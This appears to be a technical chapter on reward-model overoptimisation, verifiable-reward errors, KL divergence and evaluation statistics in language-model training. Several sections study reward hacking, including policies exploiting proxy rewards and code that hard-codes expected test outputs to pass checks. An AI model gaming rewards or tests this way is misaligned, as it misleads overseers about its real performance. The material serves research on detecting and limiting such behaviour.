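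Gao and colleagues attribute the shortfall in α, compared with the slope of the proxy score, to ordinary noise, and attribute β mostly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If they are right, collecting new comparisons on the policy's latest answers should help with the second problem but not the first. By their formula, with α = 1 and β = 0.5, a single run to d = 4 gives a gold reward of 1.23, while four runs of d = 1, with a new reward model each time, give 1 each, or 4 in total. That total is surely too high, because it assumes that α and β never change and that the curve holds over short distances, whereas Gao and colleagues expect it to fail below some minimum distance. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports later work by Wolf and colleagues in which retraining the reward model slowed overoptimisation, with smaller gains each time.

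### Whether a more accurate reward model gives a better policy

A team picking a reward model usually looks up its accuracy on a public benchmark. Larger and better-trained reward models tend to produce better policies, in Gao's experiments and elsewhere. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, compared reward models of up to 72 billion parameters. The largest gave the best results on ArenaHard, a chat benchmark, whereas a policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers. But in the same report, a higher score on RewardBench, a widely used accuracy test, didn't necessarily lead to a better ArenaHard score.

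A reward model's accuracy depends only on the order of its scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart they are. Suppose a policy writes three answers, from worst to best. Reward model A scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, in the correct order. Reward model B scores them 0.1, 0.9 and 0.8, with the top two in the wrong order. Reinforcement learning pushes each answer up or down according to how far its score is from the average. Under A, the largest push is 0.01, so the policy barely changes. Under B, the worst answer gets a push of −0.5 and the other two get 0.3 and 0.2, so the policy quickly stops writing the worst one.

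Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a lower bound on the time a policy needs to gain a fixed amount of true reward. The bound depends on reward variance, which is the variance of the reward model's scores over the answers that the policy is likely to write. The minimum time scales as this variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance a thousandfold raises the minimum tenfold. The reward model's accuracy doesn't appear in the bound. In a simplified model where training can adjust the probability of each answer separately, they also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with an almost completely inaccurate one can be fast.

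(Multiplying all of A's scores by 50 would solve the problem in the toy example. To rule out differences of that sort, Razin and colleagues put their reward models on a common scale before comparing them.)

The researchers used an existing reward model as the gold standard and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy against six others. Five of these were trained on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers by other models. The researchers made the sixth by compressing the gold scores without changing their order, which left it perfectly accurate but with a variance of 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the other five. Training against it raised the gold reward much more slowly than training against the less accurate models. For the first couple of passes over the prompts, training against one of the proxies also raised the gold reward faster than training against the gold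 reward itself, which had a variance of 0.26.

After one pass, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The negative correlation is weak evidence that accuracy hurts, because there were only six reward models and the researchers had built one of them to be accurate and slow. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain better than variance alone, with a correlation of 0.94. Accuracy also mattered more as training went on, since the gold reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and could decline. High variance makes the policy learn faster, but some of what it learns is wrong if the reward model's accuracy is low.

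Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. When Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four public reward models, the best reward model differed from policy to policy, which a single leaderboard can't show.

Unlike reinforcement learning, best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best one for it, however close together its scores are. Accuracy should therefore predict results better for best-of-n than for reinforcement learning, and Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found this in *RewardBench 2*. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished requests from real users, in six areas, including factuality, mathematics and safety. In most areas, the reward model has to pick the one right answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%.

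The study used 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers to each question from seven other benchmarks. A reward model's accuracy had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers it chose. The study then trained policies by PPO with 17 reward models. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests, and a version trained directly on the same preference data averaged 60.3. Very poor reward models produced poor policies, but every reward model that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on the benchmark produced a policy that averaged close to 60.3.

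Some of the top-scoring reward models did even worse. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy were built from different models or trained on different kinds of prompts. Malik and colleagues advise teams to apply a successful reward model's recipe to their own model rather than download the reward model itself.

These experiments may understate the problems with accuracy, for two reasons. First, choosing the best of 16 answers is mild optimisation, at 1.8 nats, so the strong correlation is weak evidence of what would happen with thousands of samples. Second, Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from several settings for each PPO run. If a policy improved and then got worse, the reported score would come from before the decline.

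In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) show that a policy's performance can fall while its reward rises. They compared two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which write an explanation before giving a verdict. The two models had nearly the same accuracy on three benchmarks. They used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy under the same conditions, and the reward climbed steadily in both runs. On tests of science, code, instruction-following and general chat, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

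The explanations differed far more than the verdicts. In one example, someone says that a presentation went terribly, and the reward model correctly picks the sympathetic answer, but because it has bullet points. Lai and colleagues call this spurious correctness and measure it as the share of correct verdicts whose explanation missed the real reason the answer was better.

| Benchmark | Accuracy: Qwen3-14B | Accuracy: RRM-32B | Spurious share: Qwen3-14B | Spurious share: RRM-32B |
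|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2 (in pairs) | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

This could lead to a collapse. In a fixed set of answers, bullet points and sympathy may occur together, so a reward model that scores answers only on bullet points will rank them correctly. But a policy in training can produce bullet points without sympathy, and the reward model will still score those answers highly.

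Lai and colleagues therefore propose counting a correct verdict only if its explanation is also sound. Across the reward models they trained, this stricter score correlated with the quality of the resulting policy at 0.92 to 0.96, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for plain accuracy. I put less weight on these figures than on the collapse.

The study covers only a handful of reward models, and their accuracies on HelpSteer3 all lie between 73% and 76%, a narrow range that makes any correlation with accuracy hard to detect. The same model, Gemini 3 Pro, also wrote the reference explanations and judged whether the others matched them. The stricter score was also misleading in at least one case. When Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B further on verdicts alone, its stricter score fell on all three benchmarks, yet the policy it produced averaged 59.4, slightly above the 59.1 from the version without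 this further training. Training on explanations as well gave the best policy, at 61.7.

### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

Some methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It treats the policy as its own reward model, with an implicit reward for each answer of

λ × log(probability under the policy / probability under the starting model)

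and applies the Bradley-Terry loss to that. Since there is no separate score to exploit, one might expect overoptimisation to disappear.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO and two related methods also lead to overoptimisation. They used each method, with seven values of λ, to train models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. As a substitute for gold reward, they had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. The win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence grew, and Gao's reinforcement learning curve fitted it well. A quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the exact form isn't settled. With loose limits on drift, models often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model overoptimised most.

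The loss allows this because it depends only on the gap between the preferred and the rejected answer. Suppose each starts with a probability of 10%, and training cuts the preferred answer to 5% and the rejected one to 1%. The gap has widened, so the loss falls, but 14 percentage points of probability have moved to answers that no rater saw. Rafailov and colleagues observed this pattern with all three methods in a small artificial task.

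The metrics that a team would naturally watch were poor predictors of the win rate. For DPO and one of the other methods, the accuracy of the implicit reward had little or no correlation with the win rate. The third method showed a weak relationship, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and it disappeared among models of the same size. The training loss was no more informative.

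### Rewards that a program can check

For mathematics and code, a program can often score the model's output by comparing a final answer with the known one or by running unit tests. Researchers call training on these scores reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It removes one large source of error, since an answer checker doesn't give extra points for length or a confident tone. But passing the check is still a proxy for being correct. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that code can pass the available tests and fail on inputs that the tests leave out. If the model produces such code more often as it trains, its average reward can rise while its real performance falls.

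The risk is greatest on hard problems. Suppose a model solves an easy problem properly in 30% of attempts and hard-codes the expected test outputs in 1%. About 3% of its rewarded answers are then fakes. If it solves a hard problem properly in only 0.1% of attempts but still hard-codes the outputs in 1%, fakes make up ten out of every eleven rewarded answers, and training will mostly reinforce them.

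A checker can also be too strict and reject good answers. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compared the effects of strict and lenient errors, using tasks with explicit decision rules so that a program could calculate the exact reward for both the decision and the reasons behind it. The researchers built seven faulty checkers, each with a defect at one stage. Training against one of the lenient checkers lowered the model's true reward in every replication, and the drop was statistically significant in most. Across four checkers, the damage rose 2.3 times as steeply with the size of the error when the checker was lenient as when it was strict. This makes sense because a lenient checker rewards the model for bad answers, while a strict one fails to reward some good ones.

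Even a correct pass-or-fail check can stop being useful for training once the model almost always passes. If a model passes with probability p, the variance of its reward is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a pass rate of 50% and about 0.01 at 99%. By Razin's argument, the model should learn very slowly when the variance is that low. In the same experiments with exact rewards, scores based only on outcomes did level off within a few steps, leaving the model little to learn from afterwards.

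Many tasks have no answer key, so teams have a language model grade answers against a checklist, or rubric, and reward the policy for each item the grader ticks. This method has the weaknesses of a reward model, even though it looks like a unit test. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two graders for training policies on medical and science questions. The weaker grader, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a reference panel on 76% to 82% of judgements, and the stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92%. With the weaker grader, the training reward rose sharply, while the panel's scores improved much less and then levelled off. The stronger grader narrowed the gap, but throughout training the panel still rejected a non-trivial share of the items for which the policy had newly gained credit.

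## KL divergence and distance from a reference model

Teams track KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) alongside the reward because a reward model is least reliable on answers unlike those it trained on. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same outputs, the divergence is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x) / Q(x))

where the sum runs over every possible output x. The result is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It isn't a distance in the ordinary sense, because swapping P and Q changes the answer. In reinforcement learning, P is usually the policy and Q the starting model, so each output counts in proportion to how often the policy produces it now.

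Suppose a model can give only three answers to a question, and training changes how often it gives each one.

| Answer | Starting model | Policy | Contribution to KL(policy‖start) | Contribution to KL(start‖policy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 70% | 0.236 | −0.168 |
| B | 30% | 29% | −0.010 | 0.010 |
| C | 20% | 1% | −0.030 | 0.599 |
| Total | | | 0.196 | 0.441 |

The policy has almost stopped giving answer C. This change barely affects the total in the direction used for reinforcement learning. In the other direction it accounts for most of the total, which would be infinite if the policy never gave C. Neither total depends on whether C is an insult or the only correct answer.

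Teams usually estimate KL divergence by sampling answers from the policy and averaging the log ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's, because it is impossible to sum over every text a language model might write. The divergence for a whole answer is the sum of the divergences at each token, so 0.01 nats per token adds up to 5 nats over 500 tokens. A KL figure is therefore hard to interpret unless it is labelled as per token or per answer.

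The best-of-n formula from the previous section, ln n − (n − 1)/n, gives the divergence per answer and follows from the definition. Let u be the share of the model's possible answers that score lower than a given one. For a single random answer, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n answers, u has density n × u^(n−1), because the other n − 1 must all score lower. The average of ln u for the best answer is −1/n, so the average log of the density is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

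The quality of the reward model doesn't enter the formula. Best-of-1,000 moves a model by 5.9 nats whether the reward model prefers the best answers or the worst. (The formula does assume that ties are rare. With the three answers above, best-of-1,000 would almost always return the top-scoring one. If that was C, the divergence would be ln 5, or 1.6 nats.)

### A budget and a dashboard number

One of KL divergence's two roles in training is to restrain the policy. The usual training objective does this by penalising divergence from the reference model. Another way is to set a budget that the divergence may not exceed. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty acted much like early stopping. Some teams adjust the penalty's weight during training to keep the divergence near a target.

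KL divergence also appears on dashboards next to the reward, where people read it as a measure of how much the model has changed. This reading can mislead even for a single training method, and Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare different methods. A policy that always writes "large" where it used to write "big" builds up divergence with no effect on quality. But suppose a policy behaves exactly as before except on one prompt in 10,000, where it now always gives a dangerous answer that the starting model would have given once in a billion attempts. The divergence on that prompt is ln(10⁹), or about 20.7 nats, so the average over all prompts is about 0.002 nats, which is too small to notice on a chart.

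### How much a KL budget can buy

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* derives a ceiling on what a policy can gain from a divergence budget K and M comparisons between answers. In its model, every possible answer has a true reward drawn independently from a normal curve with standard deviation σ, and any given answer suits a prompt with probability p. The starting model picks among suitable answers without any knowledge of their rewards. Whoever chooses the pairs to compare knows neither the rewards nor the prompt that will come up. Under these assumptions,

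gain in true reward ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The proof handles the two limits separately. For the budget K, it uses a standard inequality: the average of any function f under the policy is at most the KL divergence plus the log of the average of e^f under the starting model. Let R be an answer's true reward, μ the mean reward and t any positive number, and take f = t(R − μ). Because rewards are normal, the log term is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

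gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The data contain M comparisons, which involve at most 2M different answers, and about 2pM of these suit a given prompt. The comparisons give no information about other answers, so the expected reward of any other answer is the mean. At best, the policy finds the highest reward among the answers it has information about, and the expected maximum of m normal draws is at most σ√(2 ln m) above the mean. The extra 1 in the formula accounts for the option of falling back on an average answer.

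With p = 0.01 and 100,000 comparisons, 2pM is 2,000 and the data cap the gain at about 3.9σ. A KL budget of 7.6 nats, or about 5,400 samples per prompt for best-of-n, is enough to reach that cap, and a larger budget can't raise it. Ten times as many comparisons would raise it only to about 4.5σ. A team can't use this calculation to find its own best budget, because p is a stylised measure of how far comparisons on one prompt help with another, and nobody knows its value for a real model.

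The ceiling levels off but never falls. The paper also constructs a proxy that comes close to it by scoring each answer by its expected true reward given the comparisons. With this proxy, a larger budget never lowers the average true reward. The decline that Gao and colleagues measured must therefore come from proxies that use their data less well, or from rewards that don't fit the model. The paper's experiments selected or reweighted answers that a fixed model had already written, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people, so they don't show how well the formula describes a policy trained by reinforcement learning on human preferences.

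The paper applies the argument about K only to gains, but it also covers losses. If R follows a normal curve, so does −R, and the same steps show that a policy can't lose more than σ√(2K). With a budget of 2 nats, the true reward can rise or fall by up to 2σ. Both extremes are possible, since moving a normal curve of rewards by 2σ in either direction takes exactly 2 nats. KL therefore limits how much quality can change but doesn't indicate whether it gets better or worse.

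### When the limit on size fails

Even the limit on size depends on the assumption that rewards are normally distributed. The inequality in the proof is useful only if the average of e^(tR) is finite for some positive t. In a heavy-tailed distribution, where the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential, that average is infinite for every positive t and the limit no longer holds.

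Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting model, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model. Their construction slightly raises the probability of answers with extreme rewards. Suppose a random answer's proxy reward exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for any x above 1. Rewards above 1,000 then occur once in a billion answers. A policy that raises their share to 0.5%, and otherwise keeps the answers' relative probabilities unchanged, increases the average proxy reward by about 7.5 with a KL divergence of 0.07 nats. If the policy instead gives a share of 0.0005% to answers with rewards above a million, it achieves the same increase with a KL divergence of only 0.00014 nats. If the rewards were normally distributed with the same standard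 deviation, an increase of 7.5 would require at least 37 nats.

Kwa and colleagues treat the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. They prove that if the true reward is light-tailed, its average must approach the starting model's as the KL divergence shrinks to zero. If the errors also make the proxy heavy-tailed with a finite mean, a policy can reach a very high proxy reward at almost no divergence while its true reward barely changes. They call this catastrophic Goodhart. The result assumes that the reward depends only on the finished text, but it doesn't assume that errors are independent of quality. It proves only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think that in ordinary training with a KL penalty, reward and divergence are more likely to both grow large, which leaves room for real gains.

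They also prove a result in KL's favour. If the true reward and the error are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit. This can fail when the error depends on the true reward. Suppose true quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy is exactly right except on middling answers (those with quality between −1 and 1), where its error has mean zero and a standard deviation of 2. This proxy is unbiased and light-tailed, but the very highest scores go almost entirely to middling answers with large positive errors, so average quality falls back to zero as one selects for ever higher scores.

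Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, to see which case applies in practice. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although the larger model's scores on random strings of tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for the strings that the larger model would score highest. If a policy gave the best of these strings as 1% of its responses, divergence would rise by 13 nats and reward by only about 0.02, so that string, at least, doesn't produce a high score at low divergence. They couldn't search all possible strings, and later reward models may be different. If reward models are light-tailed, heavy tails don't explain why gold reward falls in experiments, and they suspect that errors and quality are not independent. A pass-or-fail check can't have a heavy tail, because its reward never exceeds 1, but its errors can still depend on quality.

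### KL as a predictor of forgetting

KL works better as a warning that a model is losing old skills while it learns a new one. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter language model for each of three tasks (mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools). They trained some versions by supervised fine-tuning and others by reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty, and tested each on six unrelated benchmarks. At the same level of skill on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning had forgotten much less.

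The best predictor of the forgetting was the KL divergence between the starting model and the trained one, measured on prompts from the new task. This is convenient, since a team can't test every skill a model might lose. The researchers studied the relationship most closely in a small network that sorted images of digits into odd and even and had also learned to recognise clothing. A curve based on KL explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, whichever training method they used. Measures of how far the network's parameters had moved explained between 34% and 58%.

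On this account, reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it trains the model on answers it already gives, which keeps the divergence small. Shenfeld's team tested the explanation by working out which correct labels would move the small network least. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that the size of the divergence matters more than the training method, at least in this simple case.

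In the language models, KL explained 71% of the variation. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to noisy estimates of KL and accuracy, which is plausible but unproven. They note that nobody knows whether the relationship holds for the largest models. They also measured KL with the starting model first, the opposite of the usual direction in reinforcement learning. This may not matter much, since the usual direction explained 93% of the variation in the small network.

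These results are consistent with KL measuring only the size of a change, not whether it is an improvement. There is no particular reason to expect training on chemistry to improve a model's performance on an unrelated task, so large changes in its behaviour on that task are more likely to do harm than good. The paper does not fully explain the mechanism. If two checkpoints score equally on the new task, a team has some reason to prefer the one with the lower KL, but KL does not help them judge whether the model has got better at chemistry.

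### KL and compressed models

KL divergence doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones, which matters least when the team wants no change at all. Developers often compress a finished model to make it cheaper to run, for example by quantisation, which stores each parameter with fewer bits. If the compressed model is meant to be a drop-in replacement, any departure from the original is a fault.

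Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, compared compressed models with their originals. Across six quantisation methods and seven tests, accuracy changed by at most 2 percentage points, but up to 13.6% of answers "flipped" from right to wrong or from wrong to right. KL divergence tracked these flips closely, with a rank correlation of 0.98 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Compressed models with many flips also wrote worse answers in open-ended conversation, as judged by GPT-4.

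Gains and losses roughly cancel because a model's wrong answers tend to be less certain, so a small disturbance changes them more easily. In one 70-billion-parameter model, 4-bit quantisation changed 5.0% of the right answers on MMLU and 13.2% of the wrong ones. If such a model starts with 60 right answers out of 100, it loses 3 right answers and changes about 5 wrong ones. If a little over a third of those 5 become right, it gains 2. Accuracy drops by only one point, although five answers have switched between right and wrong.

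Later work confirms that KL detects change but shows that it is less reliable for comparisons across different models and texts. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, studied 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models and counted how often the most likely next token changed. The study then checked whether KL correctly ranked pairs of copies whose rates of change differed by at least 10%. When both copies came from one model and were tested on the same text, KL ranked only 0.2% of pairs in the wrong order. Across different models and texts, it ranked 10.8% wrongly, compared with 1.3% for total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. KL's errors come mostly from averaging, since a few tokens with very large divergences can dominate the mean while changing few choices.

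Felicio also found that, for a given model and text, the number of changed choices grows roughly with the square root of KL. Halving KL therefore removes only about 30% of the changes, so a percentage reduction in KL overstates the reduction in changed choices.

Many people also use KL to predict which compressed version of a model will do best on real tasks. Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, using 28 compressed versions of one model and 41 of another. Over each full set, KL had a strong rank correlation with the average benchmark score, at −0.72 and −0.86. Among the versions closest to the original, which most people would choose from, the correlation weakened to 0.00 and −0.24.

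These last two figures are weaker evidence against KL than they seem. The researchers chose each cut-off so that the correlation below it would not be statistically significant, and with only 16 or 17 versions that differ little in quality, benchmark noise could hide a modest relationship. A test on individual coding problems gives stronger evidence. When exactly one of two compressed models solved a problem, it was the one with the lower KL on that problem only 42% to 49% of the time, no better than chance.

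Nikolić and colleagues explain the result with a simple identity. If a compressed model and its original disagree on V out of N problems, and the compressed model is right in a share f of those disagreements, then

compressed score = original score + V × (2f − 1)/N

With 80 disagreements in 1,000 problems, the score doesn't change if 40 of them are improvements, and falls by 2 points if only 30 are. Among the versions of the first model closest to the original, KL had a correlation of 0.94 with the number of disagreements, but its relationship with f was weak and varied from task to task. Felicio reports that two methods of removing parameters moved the same 4-billion-parameter model by 0.10 nats per token on school mathematics problems and changed nearly the same number of token choices, but one lowered accuracy by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8.

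Very small KL readings may not measure the size of the change correctly. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, checked the standard KL functions in PyTorch, a software library many researchers use to train models. When two distributions are nearly identical, the usual formulas subtract almost equal numbers, and rounding error dominates the result. For simple distributions in 16-bit arithmetic, more than 85% of results were off by at least 1% when the true divergence was near 0.001. At still smaller divergences, about 30% were negative, which is impossible for a true KL divergence.

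The usual advice is to replace negative values with zero, which hides those errors but leaves wrong positive values uncorrected. In one test, Yang and colleagues started a student model as an exact copy of its teacher and trained it only to keep their KL divergence low. The student should not have changed, but with the standard function, rounding errors altered it until its top choice differed from the teacher's in up to 97% of cases. When the researchers calculated the divergence from the models' raw scores with a rewritten formula, the student's top choices still matched the teacher's.

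## How a primary evaluation suite is built

Loss, reward scores and KL divergence can each favour the worse of two models, so a team needs tests it can use to choose between candidates when these metrics disagree. The tests have to cover the skills the team cares about, detect small differences between candidates, and be practical to run often. These requirements conflict, because a test of an important skill may be so noisy or so hard that it doesn't distinguish the candidates.

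Ettinger and colleagues built OlmoBaseEval to develop the Olmo 3 base models. The suite has 43 tasks, up from 11 for OLMo 2.

### Choosing and grouping the tests

The team started with the capabilities it wanted to improve, giving priority to science, medical and laboratory knowledge, mathematics and code, and then looked for benchmarks of each. Its main decisions were about training data, and a change such as adding more code should affect programming in general, not just one benchmark, so the team wanted a single score for each capability.

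The researchers collected 23,000 scores from 70 open-weight models to decide which benchmarks to group together. They assumed that two benchmarks measure similar things if they rank models similarly. Their algorithm starts with each benchmark in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose combination adds least to the variation within groups.

The team chose by hand when the algorithm should stop merging groups, and moved a few tasks so that each group had one format and all the tests that run code were together. It also split the multiple-choice tests into science subjects and the rest. The six final groups are science multiple choice, other multiple choice, short written answers, mathematics, code, and filling gaps in code. These manual changes seem reasonable, since the team wanted groups that matched the way it changed its data. Rankings of existing models also reflect how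 other developers trained them. If those developers improved two skills together, the skills will look like one, even if a new data mix could improve only one of them.

The grouping also showed that tests that ask for the letter of the right option rank models differently from tests that ask for a written answer. Programs mark written answers against a list of accepted ones, so right answers missing from the list count as wrong. The team therefore made multiple-choice versions of five written tests. On CoQA, which asks questions about a passage, Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model scores 12.4 when it writes its answers and 95.8 when it chooses from options.

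### Tests for small models

The team's largest data experiments used 1-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training one such model takes about 6 × 10²⁰ floating-point operations (FLOP), less than a thousandth of what the 32-billion-parameter model needed. To see which tests were informative at each scale, the researchers compared scores with training compute for models trained with between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ FLOP. A test is useless for decisions when scores are at chance or when most of the remaining errors are mistakes in the answer key.

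Because the main tests were too hard for models of that size, the team built a second suite, Base Easy, which measures bits per byte on a reference answer. The reference is the correct option for a multiple-choice question, a human-written solution for a mathematics problem, and the benchmark's own solution for a coding problem. The suite shows differences between models even at 190 million parameters, and the team checked that it ranked models in much the same order as the main suite. Sixteen programming languages had no reference solutions, so OpenAI's o4-mini wrote them, which means a good score on those tasks partly reflects writing code the way o4-mini does.

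The team also wanted to measure loss on real conversations without rewarding a model for picking up the style of a chat assistant. It briefly trained a small model on about 5% of the conversations and excluded the tokens that became much easier to predict. The loss on the remaining tokens should depend less on style.

The team did not use four of the benchmarks until release. Each covers one broad capability: MMLU Pro for knowledge, LBPP for code, DeepMind Math for mathematics and BIG-Bench Hard for range. For long documents, the team used RULER during development and HELMET as a held-out check. One part of HELMET reuses three RULER tasks, so good results on that part are weak evidence that the model's skill extends beyond RULER.

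### Signal and noise

The Olmo team decided which tests were too noisy using a method from *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025). The paper defines signal as the spread of scores between models trained with similar compute, and noise as the variation in one model's score across its last few checkpoints, when its ability hardly changes.

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / mean score across models

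noise = standard deviation over the last n checkpoints / mean score over those checkpoints

signal-to-noise ratio = signal / noise

Suppose 25 models score between 50 and 60 on a test, and the scores of a typical model's last checkpoints have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The ratio of the range between models to this noise is about 20. But if the models are evenly spaced, neighbouring models are only 0.42 points apart, which is less than the noise. A test with this ratio can separate good models from bad ones but can't reliably order two similar ones.

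Checkpoint noise takes almost no extra compute to measure, because teams save checkpoints anyway. To check that it reflects other kinds of randomness, Heineman and colleagues trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters each, varying the starting parameters in half of them and the order of the data in the other half. Across benchmarks, checkpoint noise explained 82% of the variation in noise from starting parameters and 86% of the variation in noise from data order.

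They then used small models trained on 25 data mixes to predict which mixes would give the best 1-billion-parameter models. Across benchmarks, the signal-to-noise ratio correlated with decision accuracy, the share of pairs of mixes ranked correctly (a correlation of 0.79). Neither signal nor noise alone predicted it well. In a separate experiment, they extrapolated from small models to one with 13 billion parameters, and the errors were larger on noisier benchmarks (a correlation of 0.65).

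Heineman and colleagues tested three ways to raise the ratio. Replacing right-or-wrong scores with bits per byte on the correct answer worked best. The ratio rose from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP, which contains short programming problems, and from 1.9 to 88.6 on a set of competition mathematics problems. Decision accuracy improved on 90% of benchmarks. But their definition of decision accuracy applies the same metric to the small and large models, so this result doesn't show whether a small model's bits per byte predict which problems the larger model will solve. Bits per byte also increased the extrapolation error on some tests, including from 7.6% to 27.8% on SQuAD, a reading test.

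Averaging the last few checkpoints helped less, raising decision accuracy for the average of all 30 tests from 68.9% to 71.3%. The third method was to drop noisy parts of a benchmark, and using only 16 of MMLU's 57 subjects raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points. Heineman and colleagues suggest that a low ratio may indicate a faulty answer key, because 10 of the 20 subjects with the most errors were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. This is weak evidence, since chance alone would produce an overlap of about 7. Dropping subjects also has the drawback that a team that keeps 16 no longer tests the other 41.

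Ettinger and colleagues faced this trade-off with two tests. They removed BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, because models kept switching between favouring the more common answer and the less common one. CruxEval, in which models predict the inputs and outputs of short programs, was also too noisy for the code average, but they kept it and reported it separately because nothing else in the suite measured that skill. They reduced noise elsewhere by replacing samples of 1,000 questions with full test sets and by letting models attempt mathematics and code problems several times.

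However, the ratio doesn't account for whether one model scored well because the test happened to include questions that suited it, since checkpoint noise is measured on the same questions every time. A test with ten questions could have an excellent ratio if every model answered consistently from one checkpoint to the next.

### Error bars and paired comparisons

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, deals with this kind of luck by treating a test's questions as a random sample from all the questions it might have contained. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

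standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

If a model scores 60% on 500 questions, the standard error of its score is 2.2 percentage points. If a second model with similar accuracy answers a different 500 questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √(2.2² + 2.2²), or 3.1 points. To be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, the difference would have to exceed 1.96 standard errors, or about 6 points.

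A team can do much better by giving both models the same questions. Hard questions then lower both scores, and much of the luck cancels out:

standard error of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

Here r is the correlation between the two models' scores on individual questions. Suppose that on 500 questions, both models are right on 240 and both wrong on 140. Only model A is right on 70, and only model B on 50, so A leads by 62% to 58%. Only the 120 disagreements matter, and the standard error of the difference is 2.2 points instead of 3.1. The lead is 1.8 standard errors, still just short of significance.

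Applying the formula to two models with accuracy near 60% gives these figures. The last column is for a team that wants an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of one point.

| Comparison | Standard error with 500 questions | Questions for a measured one-point gap to be significant | Questions for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different questions | 3.1 points | 18,400 | 37,700 |
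| Same questions, r = 0.5 | 2.2 points | 9,200 | 18,800 |
| Same questions, r = 0.8 | 1.4 points | 3,700 | 7,500 |

The middle row is a good default. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the variance of a paired difference is usually close to p(1 − p). For two models of similar accuracy, that corresponds to a correlation of 0.5.

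Wang also separates data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, from prediction noise, which occurs because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Asking each question several times and averaging the scores reduces only prediction noise, but prediction noise is usually the larger of the two in paired comparisons. On HumanEval, which has 164 problems, two models with accuracy near 50% must differ by 11 points to be distinguished if the comparison is unpaired and each model answers once. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing with repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4.

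Another of Wang's examples compares two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. With one answer per problem, the paired difference was 1.7 standard errors. Averaging each problem's score over five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors.

New questions are a better use of compute than repeated answers to the same questions. With n questions and K answers to each, the variance of the average is (D + P/K)/n, where D is the data variance and P is the prediction variance of a single answer. For a fixed total of M = nK answers, this equals (KD + P)/M, which is smallest when K is 1. Repeating questions makes sense when a team has run out of new ones.

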